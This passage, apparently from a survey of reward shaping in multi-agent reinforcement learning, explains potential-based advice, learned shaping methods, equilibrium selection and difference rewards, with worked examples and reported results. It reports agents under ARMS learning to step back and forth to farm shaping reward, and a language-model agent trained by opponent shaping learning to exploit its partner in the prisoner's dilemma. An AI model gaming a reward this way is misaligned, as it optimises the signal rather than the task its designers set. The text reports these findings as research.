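where α and β are positive constants. The second version also subtracted a constant times the angle between the agent's movement and the direction of its landmark. This told the agent which way to move, and it gave the best scores, especially with more agents. The largest navigation test had six agents. In the predator task, which had three predators and one prey, both versions used distances to the prey.

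The exponential makes the advice stronger near the target. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and no discounting, a single agent gains 0.04 by moving from distance 10 to distance 9, and 0.09 by moving from distance 2 to distance 1. Xiao and colleagues report that a linear potential, which gives the same reward for each step towards the target, didn't work. The formula they print for it lacks a minus sign, so it would reward moving away from the target. The missing sign may be a misprint, but it makes the failure hard to interpret.

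They also compared SAM with a method that spreads the total reward evenly over an episode. That method scored lowest in all three tasks, probably because an evenly spread reward doesn't show when an agent reached a landmark or hit another agent.

Assigning landmarks helped because agents without an assignment could head for different landmarks at different times. It also meant that the designer, rather than the agents, chose among the 720 ways to divide six landmarks among six agents.

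The experiments do not test the theorem directly, because the convergence proof doesn't cover the algorithm they used. That algorithm was MADDPG, a standard actor-critic method for groups of agents, with neural networks as critics and without the step that keeps the parameters in a bounded region. The advice helped in two of the three tasks, based on scores averaged over the last 1,000 training episodes.

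### Advice in the form of any reward

A person may prefer to write a reward such as "1 point whenever the robot moves right or down" because it is easier than building a potential. Harutyunyan et al. (2015) proposed dynamic potential-based advice, which learns an action potential from such a reward while the agent trains.

Call the person's reward R. The program keeps a second table, Φ, which starts at zero, and updates it as though −R were the reward:

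Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

Here β is a learning rate. Once the table has converged, the bracketed term averages zero, so the look-ahead reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R(s, a) on average. The agent now receives the advice as the person wrote it.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can change the best policy even if Φ starts at zero. The method's designers had believed it could not, because they thought the leftover for every action was the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), so an agent with Φ₀ = 0 could choose the action with the highest shaped value. But the leftover equals the initial potential only for the first state-action pair the agent visits. When the agent chooses action a in state s at a later time t, the leftover is −Φₜ(s, a), and by then the potential is no longer zero and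 differs between actions.

The flaw is easy to see once the table has settled, because the agent is then training on a plain bonus. Suppose γ = 0.3, entering the goal gives 1, and the advice gives 1 for each step away from it. An agent next to the goal earns 1 by entering. If it steps away and back forever, it earns 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10, so it does better by never entering the goal.

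Behboudian and her co-authors tested bad advice of this kind on a 2 × 2 grid, with the same γ and 50 runs. The agent with dynamic advice did not settle on the best route, even when they raised the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5. Earlier tests, on a 20 × 20 grid and a task of balancing a pole on a cart, had not revealed the problem because they used only good advice. Behboudian's group repeated both tasks and found that good advice did speed up learning.

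The obvious fix is to choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). This recovered the best route on the small grid despite the bad advice. But with good advice, the agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice pushes an advised action's potential below zero, and the potential keeps falling as the agent updates the table. Suppose the potential was −1 when the agent took the action, which added 1 to the action's shaped value. If the potential has since fallen to −3, the corrected score is 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent prefers an untried action, which scores 0.

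Behboudian and colleagues therefore took the advice out of the reward. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping, one table Q learns from the environment reward alone and a separate table Φ learns from the advice as before. The agent combines them only when it chooses an action, picking the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign is there because advised actions have negative potentials. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches zero after C episodes. From then on the agent acts on its estimates of the real task, which contain no advice.

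This method found the best route on the small grid with bad advice and sped up learning with good advice, slightly on the small grid and more on the two larger tasks. But the researchers tuned C separately for each case, using C = 5 for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice on the small grid. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way, and fading out bad advice slowly wastes training time, though it doesn't change the final goal.

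The proof and the tests cover a single agent. In a group, the method doesn't change any agent's reward, so the equilibria stay the same. The advice can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach, because other agents adapt to the advised actions before the weight fades. No result guarantees that a group of such agents will converge.

### Separate policies for assistance rewards

Separating the advice from the real task also works with neural networks and several agents. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) train several policies for each agent. One policy learns from the environment reward, and each of the others learns from one assistance reward, an extra reward that comes more often but may favour the wrong behaviour. A controller trained only on the environment reward chooses which policy acts at each step.

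All the policies learn from the experience that any of them collects. A policy that pursues an assistance reward may happen to win, and the policy for the real task can learn from that episode. If the assistance reward is misleading, the controller can stop using the policy trained on it. Sharing experience requires off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning can do this without modification. PPO, a common policy gradient method, normally needs fresh experience from its own policy, so the researchers added a correction for the difference between the two policies.

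They tested the method on a StarCraft battle with three marines, in which the team received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The assistance reward counted only damage to the enemy and ignored the team's own survival. Agents trained on it, either alone or added to the win reward, won about half of their battles. Wins were too rare for agents to learn from the win reward alone. Switching from the assistance reward to the win reward halfway through training could destabilize learning. The ensemble won close to 100% of its battles, both with a value-based learner and with PPO.

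An older method, which gives each agent two policies and limits how much they differ, did about as well with PPO. The test therefore supports keeping the two objectives apart, but doesn't show that the controller is the best way to do it. Yang and colleagues state that their approach converges to the optimal policy with off-policy algorithms such as tabular Q-learning. They limit the approach to teams that share a goal and train together, so the claim does not extend to agents with competing interests. Training several policies per agent also takes more computation than training one.

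### A second agent that places the rewards

ROSA replaces the person's advice with a second learning agent. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards Using a Game of Two Partners*, call the two agents the Controller, which performs the task, and the Shaper, which decides where to add reward. The Shaper does not act in the environment. In each state it decides whether to switch the shaping reward on and, if so, chooses a number bₜ. The Controller then receives

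F = bₜ − bₜ₋₁/γ

on top of the environment reward. This is the look-back form, with the Shaper's number in place of a fixed potential. The numbers are zero at the start and end of each period of shaping, so the additions cancel. For instance, with γ = 1, the numbers 0, 2, 5 and 0 produce rewards of 2, 3 and −5. Once the reward is on, it switches off at random with a fixed probability per step.

The Shaper receives the same reward as the Controller, including the shaping reward, but loses 1 point each time it switches the shaping reward on. This penalty encourages it to intervene only where the shaping reward helps. The Shaper also receives a bonus when the Controller visits unfamiliar states, and this bonus shrinks as those states become familiar.

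Mguni et al. prove that the Controller's best policies stay the same whatever the Shaper does, and that the two learning processes converge together, including when linear functions approximate the values. They also prove that after some finite number of updates the Controller does at least as well as it would without the Shaper. The theorem doesn't bound that number, so the Controller could still do worse at first.

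In one test, a maze had a nearby exit worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1. The Shaper learned to place rewards along the path to the better exit, and the Controller gradually stopped using the other one. In a maze with a large empty area, a method that rewarded only novelty drew the agent into that area, while the Shaper learned not to place rewards there. ROSA also clearly outperformed the best competing method on a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards and on the video game *Gravitar*, and roughly matched it on *Solaris* and *Super Mario*. Even without its novelty bonus, ROSA outperformed plain PPO on a 25 × 25 grid.

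Although ROSA is a game between two agents, only one of them performs the task. Mguni and colleagues do not prove or test whether ROSA works for a team of Controllers, where each would also have to adapt to the others. ROSA also doesn't give a person a direct way to say "pass now". It suits tasks in which the environment reward already expresses the goal and nobody has a useful hint to give.

### Rewards learned from rankings

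ARMS, Abboud and Gal's method, also builds its own reward, but for several task learners at once. During training, it replaces the environment reward with one that a neural network learns from rankings of the agents' behaviour. The rankings come from the environment reward, though a person could in principle supply them, as in methods that learn from human feedback.

Training alternates between two phases. First, the agents practise with the current learned reward, and the program stores short segments of their behaviour. Then it draws pairs of segments, checks which earned a given agent more environment reward, and adjusts the network to give that segment the higher total learned reward. If the learned totals of two segments are x and y, the model's probability that the first is better is eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ). Totals of 1 and 0 give a probability of 0.73, and training raises this towards 1 if the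 first segment was better.

The theorem behind ARMS holds only if the learned reward ranks all trajectories as the environment reward does, transitions are deterministic and the other agents don't randomize. In the tested version, however, the agents randomize, and the network sees only one agent's current observation and action. Segments lasted 16 steps, but in most tests the environment reward arrived every 20 steps, so some segments contained no reward to rank. The theorem therefore motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that the trained network preserves the equilibria.

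Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20 × 20 grid in which 30% of cells were obstacles. Each agent had to reach a target and then received a new one. A planner marked a route for each agent, and every 20 steps the program gave the agent a reward of 0.01 for each marked cell it had entered in those steps. The table gives averages for agents trained with PPO and separate critics. The first three rows show total environment reward in training, and the last three show collisions per step on 50 new maps.

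| Measure | Agents | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| Reward | 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| Reward | 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| Collisions | 8 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| Collisions | 16 | 2.88 | 2.96 | 1.96 |
| Collisions | 32 | 7.77 | 6.62 | 4.27 |

The reward figures overstate how well the ARMS agents did in those runs. The whole group reached only about 2.6 targets per 256-step episode with 32 agents, and about 0.5 with 16. Many agents had learned to step back and forth, collecting the reward for a marked cell on every second step. The learned reward was then trained on more of this behaviour, so each phase reinforced the other.

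Raising PPO's exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35 reduced the problem. The same groups then reached about 30 and 8 targets per episode. The increase helped less in some cases, such as eight agents with a shared critic, which went only from 0.8 to 1.3 targets. The collision figures come from agents with the higher setting. The published target counts cover only ARMS, so they don't show whether agents without shaping would have reached fewer.

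Agents get environment reward for going back and forth, and more exploration does not change that. ARMS learns to rank behaviour by this reward, so even a perfect ranking would keep the loophole. ARMS had an advantage over the other methods when the environment reward was delayed, but not when it arrived at every step. A designer who uses ARMS still has to make sure that the delayed reward measures the task.

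## Steering the group to the equilibrium the person prefers

Potential-based shaping does not change a game's equilibria, but it can change which one the agents learn, because it changes what they try early in training. Devlin and Kudenko point out that shaping even one agent can lead the whole group to a different equilibrium. This is the main use of shaping with several agents and also its main danger, because a poorly chosen shaping reward can trap the group in a poor equilibrium.

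Each equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the learners tend to end up there. Suppose the delivery robots start training with a slight tendency to keep right in the corridor. Each robot then does better by keeping right, so the tendency grows until they all do. A slight initial tendency to keep left would grow in the same way. Early in training, a small potential favoring the right-hand side can therefore determine which side the robots settle on.

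### Good and bad hints in the coordination game

In Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, two agents can take the safe reward of 9 or enter s2 and try to match actions. The good potential rose from 10 in s2 to 15 after a match. The bad potential was 15 after a mismatch instead. The table compares results from 100 runs of 100,000 episodes each.

| Potential | Agents learned to match | Speed of learning |
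|---|---|---|
| none | 72% of the time | settled after about 29,000 episodes |
| good | 100% | passed the unshaped agents' final rate within 2,000 episodes |
| bad | 0%; they took the safe branch | settled after about 10,000 episodes |

The bad potential kept the agents from reaching the best outcome. In effect, they started out valuing a mismatch at 15 and a match at 0. They probably tried mismatches until s2 looked worse than the safe branch. Once agent 1 stopped entering s2, the pair had few chances to discover that matching gave a higher reward.

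In Devlin's 2013 thesis, the same bad potential had the opposite effect. He used the shorter version of the game from the tests with random potentials, with a safe reward of 5, γ = 0.99 and only 500 episodes. Unshaped agents rarely learned to match in this version. The agents at first explored 30% of the time, and this rate fell by 1% of its value after each episode. By episode 250 it was only about 2.4%, so the unshaped agents may have given up on s2 too early.

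In this version, agents with the potential that favoured mismatching learned to match more often than agents with the good potential. Devlin attributes this to the mismatching potential drawing agents into s2, where matching still gave the better immediate result. If the environment reward arrives on entering the next state, a match gives 10 − 10 = 0 and a mismatch gives −10 + 0.99 × 15 − 10 = −5.15. A third potential, which favoured the safe branch, led the agents to settle there every time.

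Devlin changed several settings at once, so the two experiments don't show which change reversed the effect, only that a designer can't predict the outcome from the potential alone. The outcome also depends on the learning algorithm. In a grid world where two agents had to reach separate goals, Devlin found that independent Q-learners eventually performed equally well with or without shaping, while joint-action learners with the same settings found a good joint policy only with shaping.

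### Hints for a soccer team

In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) tested potentials in a much larger problem. KeepAway is a simulated soccer exercise played in a square area, where a team of keepers tries to keep the ball from the takers, who have one player fewer. The takers learned while the keepers followed a fixed program. A taker could either tackle the keeper who had the ball or mark another keeper. It lost 1 point every time step and received 10 when its team won the ball.

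The first hint rewarded takers for spreading out, because takers who stand together leave more passes open. The second hint used potentials for actions to encourage one taker to tackle and the others to mark. A third set of takers received both hints.

Devlin's thesis gives the fuller results, from 30 repetitions of each case:

| Takers against keepers | Pitch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 3 | 20 m and 30 m | no significant difference |
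| 2 against 3 | 40 m | shaped takers began better but ended worse |
| 2 against 3 | 50 m | shaped takers led for about 8 hours of training, then the others caught up |
| 3 against 4 | 40 m | takers told to spread out ended best |
| 3 against 4 | 50 m | all shaped teams ended better than the unshaped one |
| 4 against 5 | 40 m and 50 m | takers told to spread out ended best |

On the 40-metre pitch with two takers, the unshaped team caught up with the shaped team after two hours of training and was significantly better after eight. The 2011 paper warned that shaping could worsen the final result, but its graphs were chosen to show the benefits.

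The role hint worked less well in larger teams because Devlin had designed it for two takers. With three or four, it encouraged several players to mark but did not specify whom each should mark, and they kept switching between opponents.

The thesis also includes the reverse exercise, in which three keepers learned where to stand without the ball. A potential that rose with the distance between keepers helped them hold the ball longer at the end of training. The improvement was clear with one description of the state and weaker with another (p = 0.07).

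Devlin attributes these differences to the teams learning different joint policies. Takers given a stronger spreading hint were further apart on average, which is some direct evidence for this. But the experiments measured playing time and distances, and did not establish that the final policies were equilibria. Some teams may have stopped improving before they reached one.

### Leading a partner to cooperate

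In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the agents play repeatedly and remember the last round, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium too. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) used a potential to help a learner reach the cooperative equilibrium. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the other player 0.

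The researchers first looked for a cooperative strategy that would be stable after any history. They checked all 16 deterministic strategies that depend only on the last round, and found three that are best responses to themselves whatever happened in that round. One always defects, and another, called grim, cooperates only after mutual cooperation. The third, called Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Pavlov had by far the highest average reward.

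The value of each state under Pavlov then served as the potential. With γ = 0.9 and no exploration, the value after matching choices is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, because both players cooperate from then on. After different choices, both defect once and then return to cooperation, so the value is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. A player who defects during cooperation gets 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, less than the 30 from cooperating. If the reward for defecting alone were 5 instead of 4, defection would be worth 30.2 and Pavlov would no longer be stable. Babes and her co-authors note that this version of the game requires a memory of two rounds.

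They gave the potential to one Q-learner and paired it with an ordinary Q-learner. Each of the 1,000 runs lasted 40,000 rounds, and the table gives average rewards over the last 5,000 rounds. Tit-for-tat is a fixed strategy that copies the partner's last choice.

| Strategy | With a Q-learner: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | With a partner that always cooperates: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
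| Q-learning | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Q-learning with the potential | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

With the potential, far fewer pairs ended up with poor results, though the median hardly changed and the upper quartile was slightly lower. Tit-for-tat led the other learner more reliably than the shaped learner did, but it missed the higher reward available from a partner that always cooperates. The shaped learner found that reward, as the invariance theorem predicts for an opponent with a fixed policy.

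The shaped agent's success as a leader depended on the learning rates, which were 0.01 for the shaped agent and 0.02 for its partner. If the partner learns too slowly, the shaped agent abandons its initial estimates before the partner has adapted to them, and then follows the partner. Babes and colleagues consider this unavoidable for an agent that must be able to both lead and follow.

### A bonus for taking turns

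A designer can also steer the group with a bonus that is not potential-based, but must then check how it affects the equilibria. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, studied agents that schedule household appliances when electricity costs more at times of high demand. In one example, two households each want to run an appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. If both do so, each pays $500. If one waits until the other has finished, each pays $250, and the one that waits also bears inconvenience equivalent to $300. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but neither household wants to be the one that waits. If they took turns, each household's average cost would be $400, including the inconvenience.

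In a simplified version of the game, each household has a cost of 1 if both run their appliances at the preferred time. If only one moves its appliance to another time, its cost is 1 + p and the other's is 0. If both move, each has a cost of 2 + p. The inconvenience p is between 0 and 1, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to stay at the preferred time.

When rounds repeat, one household can move first and then alternate with the other. Its total cost is then (1 + p)/(1 − δ²), where δ is the discount factor, compared with 1/(1 − δ) if neither household ever moves. Alternating has a lower cost only if p < δ. At p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, for example, the cost is about 7.9 with alternating and 10 if neither moves. Never moving is still an equilibrium in this case, so the households may not find the lower-cost arrangement.

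Perera and her co-authors simulated how strategies would spread through two populations if better-performing ones became more common. They used p = 0.5 and 1,000 random starting mixtures. At δ = 0.51, most simulations ended with nobody moving. At δ = 0.95, more of them ended in turn-taking.

The researchers then added a bonus for agents that gave up their own cheapest schedule when doing so lowered prices for others. An agent received it only if its own cost and the population's cost were both below average. Agents could check this from total demand and prices, without knowing other households' preferences. With a large bonus, the simulations converged to turn-taking at both values of δ, which cut costs by about 25%.

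Perera's team reports that the bonus left the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomizes, in place. It moved the mixed equilibrium, in which each household randomizes between starting at its preferred time and starting at another time, and then copies the other's last choice. According to the cost formulas, at p = 0.5 and δ = 0.51, starting at another time is better only if the other household starts at its preferred time with a probability above 99.7%. The bonus lowers this threshold to about 51%. Turn-taking was already an equilibrium, but the bonus gave it a much larger basin of attraction.

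This holds only when p is below δ. At p = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the household that moves first pays about 7% more than it would if nobody moved, so turn-taking is not an equilibrium of the original game. A large enough bonus makes turn-taking an equilibrium, but the agent would then learn a pattern that its owner has reason to reject.

Perera and colleagues also simulated populations in which only one side used the bonus, and found that both sides paid less than if neither had used it. At low values of δ, however, households without the bonus gained more, because agents with it were more likely to move first.

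The bonus also helped reinforcement learning agents in a test with two households that each had two appliances. That game had two equilibria, one of which was the best outcome for the group. Agents with the bonus reached the better equilibrium more often than agents without it, which tended to reach the worse one. The paper plots average costs for this test but doesn't report how often runs reached each equilibrium.

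### Guiding one agent

Guiding every agent in a large group may be impractical. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, guide one agent and rely on the others to adapt to it. Their example is a busy junction, where one car that yields at the right moment can set a pattern for the rest.

The method starts from an influence diagram, a graph that shows the agents' decisions, the information available for each decision and the resulting payoffs. It uses this diagram to build a second graph, which has an arrow from one decision to another if an agent must know the first to make the second well. Two robots that meet in a corridor form a loop in this second graph, because the best side for each depends on the side the other chooses. If they learn independently, they may learn incompatible rules. Outside guidance for one robot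 breaks the loop, because the other can then adapt to a rule that no longer depends on its own.

A small neural network, the pre-policy module, provides the guidance. Its inputs are the chosen agent's observations and a measure of progress towards the person's additional goal. Its output goes into the network that estimates values for that agent. The total utility is the sum of two parts:

U(total) = U(task) + U(secondary)

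The chosen agent learns from both parts, and the others learn only from the task. Training is meant to maximize the probability of the desired total. Liu and her co-authors prove that, under some technical conditions, an intervention exists that maximizes this probability, but they do not prove that training will find it.

The method assumes that several equilibria give the highest possible task utility and that the person's secondary goal is to reach a particular one of them. Keeping right in the corridor qualifies if keeping left is just as fast. Choosing the safe branch in the coordination game conflicts with the task, because it gives 9 instead of 10. The designer also has to know the structure of the influence diagram, which can be difficult in a realistic setting.

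Even when these conditions hold, the other equilibria can remain. In the coordination game, suppose agent 2 receives a bonus of 1 for choosing a in s2. The total reward is then highest when both agents choose a. But if they have already settled on b, agent 2 would get −10 + 1 = −9 by switching alone, compared with 10 for staying. The bonus would have to exceed 20 to remove that equilibrium. With a smaller bonus, the equilibrium they reach still depends on how they explore.

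Liu and her colleagues tested the module in Particle World's cooperative navigation task and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In the main Hanabi test, the secondary goal was to follow "5 Save", a human convention for giving hints that stop a partner from discarding a five. Each result came from five training runs.

In the navigation task, independent Q-learners with the module did about as well on the task as jointly trained agents. In Hanabi, independent learners with the module matched or outperformed jointly trained ones. Replacing the module with a simple bonus for the secondary goal also got the agents to meet that goal, but they did worse on the task. When every agent had a module, task performance stayed about the same, but the group often failed to meet the secondary goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that compatible guidance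 is hard to learn for many agents at once.

In Hanabi, the researchers scored how closely the players followed the convention. They treat the high scores as strong evidence that the agents reached the preferred equilibrium, but to confirm an equilibrium, they would also have to test whether any player could gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs.

An agent can also steer others through its own actions, without changing their rewards. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested pairs of language-model agents in a repeated stag hunt, where hunting stag gives a higher reward than hunting hare, but only if both players do it. Of the ordinary pairs, 90% settled on hare, but all pairs settled on stag when one agent had trained across several rounds of its partner's learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained the same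 way learned to exploit its partner, averaging 3.96 points per round while the partner averaged 0.10.

### How safe is steering?

The invariance theorem rules out new equilibria, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents will settle on one, a question Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't address. It also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium will be as good as the one the agents would have reached without the hint. In the coordination game, the bad potential reduced the group's reward by 1 point per episode. In the stag hunt, the same kind of mistake would reduce each player's reward from about 4 to 1.

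There is no general theorem for predicting which equilibrium a group of learners will reach. Under policy gradient methods, agents that start close enough to a stable Nash equilibrium will approach it and stay there. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) points out that this local result doesn't establish where agents will go from an arbitrary start. The paper therefore seeks to raise the probability that they enter the basin of a preferred equilibrium within a limited time.

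Its method adds a correction to each agent's updates, based on how the agent's policy will affect what its peers learn. This correction may not vanish at a Nash equilibrium, so the agents can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Fading the correction out once the agents are in the right basin solves this problem, because ordinary learning then takes over and the local result applies again. Tests with neural networks were noisier than the simpler ones, but broadly supported the claim that the correction affects which equilibrium the agents reach.

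The same schedule could make a plain bonus safer. If a turn-taking bonus fades after the households have begun to alternate, they should keep alternating as long as p is below δ and they are well inside the basin. If p is above δ, the first household has a reason to stop alternating once the bonus is gone. Fading the bonus would also show whether the agents had learned an equilibrium of the original game.

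According to Garrido-Merchán, there is a stronger convergence result for a class of games, including those with a common reward, in which independent policy gradient methods converge to a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may not be the best one. In the coordination game, for example, both agents receive the same reward, and a pair that always takes the safe 9 has converged to a Nash equilibrium.

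## Dividing the signal among the agents

In the coordination game, both agents receive the same reward, and each can still work out which of its own actions help. This gets harder as the group grows because more agents affect the shared reward. The designer therefore has to decide which reward each agent should receive, a problem known as credit assignment. One well-tested solution is the difference reward, which gives each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent.

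### Team rewards and private rewards

Suppose a delivery robot works alongside 100 others, each with an even chance of delivering a parcel each hour. If every robot's reward is the team's hourly total, delivering a parcel adds 1 to the robot's reward, while the other robots' deliveries make that reward vary with a standard deviation of 5. The robot therefore needs many hours of experience to detect the effect of its own choices.

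A private reward, based only on what happens around one agent, removes this noise but can set the agent against the team. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 100 tourists who choose among five sections of a beach. A section with x tourists has the value

x e^(−x/ψ)

which is highest when x equals the section's capacity ψ, set at 7. The team reward is the sum over all sections. There are far too many tourists for the beach, so the best arrangement sacrifices one section. Four sections hold 7 tourists each and the fifth holds the other 72, for a total of 10.3. An even spread of 20 per section gives only 5.7.

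Suppose each tourist's private reward is the value of their own section. In the best arrangement, a tourist in the crowd of 72 receives about 0.002 but could get 2.55 by joining a section of 7, so everyone in the crowd has the same reason to leave. But the even spread is an equilibrium, because a tourist who moves from one section of 20 to another lowers their own reward from 1.15 to 1.05.

Private rewards can also encourage free-riding. In *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues simulated a power station in which nine agents each control one generator and a tenth generator makes up any shortfall. An agent rewarded only for keeping its own fuel cost low can produce less and leave the rest to the tenth generator. Agents with private rewards performed poorly in this test.

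### The difference reward

The difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G(z) is the team's score and G(z₋ᵢ) is the score it would have had without agent i's contribution. The second term is called the counterfactual.

Suppose three robots have to cover two sites, and the team scores 1 point for each site with at least one robot. If two robots are at site A and one is at site B, the team scores 2. Without one of the robots at A, the team would still score 2, so each of those robots earns 2 − 2 = 0. Without the robot at B, the team would score 1, so that robot earns 2 − 1 = 1. The table compares this with a private reward of 1 for being at any site.

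| Positions | Team reward for each robot | Private rewards | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three at A | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| two at A, one at B | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

When all three robots are at A, a robot that moves to B raises its difference reward from 0 to 1, while its private reward stays the same. The difference rewards in the second row add up to 1 although the team scored 2, because each measures what the team would lose if that robot alone were removed. Either robot at A has a reward of 0 because it could leave without lowering the team's score, but if both left, the site would be empty.

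In a single-step task, the counterfactual doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's action changes its difference reward and the team's score by the same amount. The agent's best responses are therefore the same under both rewards, and so are the equilibria.

On the beach, this makes the best arrangement stable. A tourist on a section with 7 people has a difference reward of about 0.03. A tourist in the crowd has a difference reward of about −0.0003, but moving to another section as its eighth person would lower it to −0.02.

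Difference rewards are less safe in tasks with several steps, because an agent's earlier actions can affect the counterfactual. Suppose robot A can either unlock a gate or drive to an office. If it unlocks the gate, robot B can deliver three parcels on the next step. If it drives to the office, A can deliver one parcel itself on the next step, but B can't deliver any while the gate is locked. The team does better if A unlocks the gate. But if the program then calculates the counterfactual by removing A from the current state, the gate is still open and B still delivers three parcels, so A earns 3 − 3 = 0. A earns 1 − 0 = 1 if it goes to the office, so it learns to leave the gate locked.

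Replaying the whole episode without A would solve this problem. Nobody would unlock the gate in the replay, so A would earn 3 − 0 = 3 for unlocking it. The replay requires a simulator and a model of how the other agents would behave without A.

Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, proved that difference rewards preserve the order of an agent's rewards within any one state. They concluded that difference rewards also preserve, in each state, any property that depends only on this order, such as whether an action leads to a Nash equilibrium reward. The gate example is consistent with their theorem, because A's two choices give the same immediate reward of 0. The best plan changes because the choices lead to different states with different counterfactuals. Devlin and colleagues also warn that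 because difference rewards are not potential-based, they must alter the equilibria in some tasks.

The amount of computation needed for difference rewards depends on how the team's score is calculated. In general, the program must evaluate the score once for the real outcome and once more for each agent, or 101 times per step for 100 agents. The beach problem needs less computation because a tourist affects only one section, so the difference reward is that section's value minus its value with one fewer person. The designer also needs to know the scoring formula or have a model that can estimate it. Researchers have done this for tasks as complex as managing air traffic over the United States.

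Removing an agent doesn't always make sense. A power station with a missing generator might fail to meet demand, so Mannion and his co-authors assumed instead that the generator kept its output from the hour before. The agent chose that output, so its earlier actions affect the counterfactual here too. If an agent's fuel cost is 10 too high in one hour, it loses 10 immediately but gains 10 in the next hour's comparison. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.75, that gain is worth 7.5, so the agent loses only 2.5 overall. A fixed default output would avoid this distortion.

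### Combining difference rewards with potentials

An agent with a difference reward still has to discover good behaviour by trial and error, and a potential can help it do so. Devlin, Yliniemi and their co-authors proposed two combinations. The first, called CaP (counterfactual as potential), keeps the team reward and uses the counterfactual as each agent's potential:

CaP: G + γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ)

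The second, called DRiP (difference rewards incorporating potential-based reward shaping), starts from the difference reward and adds a potential written by the designer:

DRiP: G − G(s′₋ᵢ) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

CaP preserves the equilibria of the game with the team reward, as long as the potential is zero at the end of each episode. It also doesn't require the designer to invent a potential. DRiP preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may differ from those of the original game, as the gate example shows.

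Both formulas contain the counterfactual, but only DRiP uses it to subtract the other agents' contribution from the reward for each outcome. In CaP, the agent gains the counterfactual when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves, so the other agents' contribution remains in the return. CaP therefore works as a hint that favours states in which the other agents are doing well.

The researchers tested both methods on the beach with 100 Q-learners and 30 runs per case. The largest earlier test of potential-based shaping had five learning agents. In the version with one step per episode, agents did poorly with private rewards, better with the team reward, and better still with difference rewards. DRiP gave the best final result and converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. Convergence meant the first ten consecutive episodes within 5% of the final average.

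That speed-up came from a potential that assigned each tourist to a section according to the best arrangement, with 7 on each of four sections and 72 on the middle one. When the researchers instead used a potential that encouraged tourists to move to slightly overcrowded sections, the final results got worse. Even so, DRiP with this bad potential finished level with the team reward with its best potential.

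CaP did better than the plain team reward but worse than the team reward with the hand-written potential. When each episode had five steps instead of one, CaP did better than the hand-written potential. DRiP was again the best method overall.

In a second test, four agents explored a grid with four points of interest near the corners. One point was worth 5 and the others 1, and the team received credit only for the closest observation of each. The potential was the distance from the centre, where the agents started, so it did not indicate which point was worth 5.

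On a 10 × 10 grid, private rewards and difference rewards worked equally well, and DRiP did best. On a 100 × 100 grid where actions sometimes failed, private rewards beat difference rewards, and DRiP scored 196% higher than difference rewards alone. This is likely because agents saw nothing beyond a distance of 10, so most of the large grid gave them no reward to learn from. Devlin and colleagues note that difference rewards work best when the score changes gradually everywhere.

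CaP is recommended when the designer needs the equilibrium guarantee, and DRiP when performance matters more. Using both usually did worse than difference rewards alone, because the second signal added noise but no new information.

### Several objectives at once

A person may want a team to pursue several conflicting objectives, such as cheap electricity and low emissions. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other possible outcome improves one objective without making another worse. Many outcomes usually meet this condition, and the person has to choose among them. A common method is to give each objective a weight and train the agents on the weighted sum.

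Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are Pareto-optimal, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The theorem about difference rewards within a single state applies to each objective separately, but it has the same limitation in tasks with several steps.

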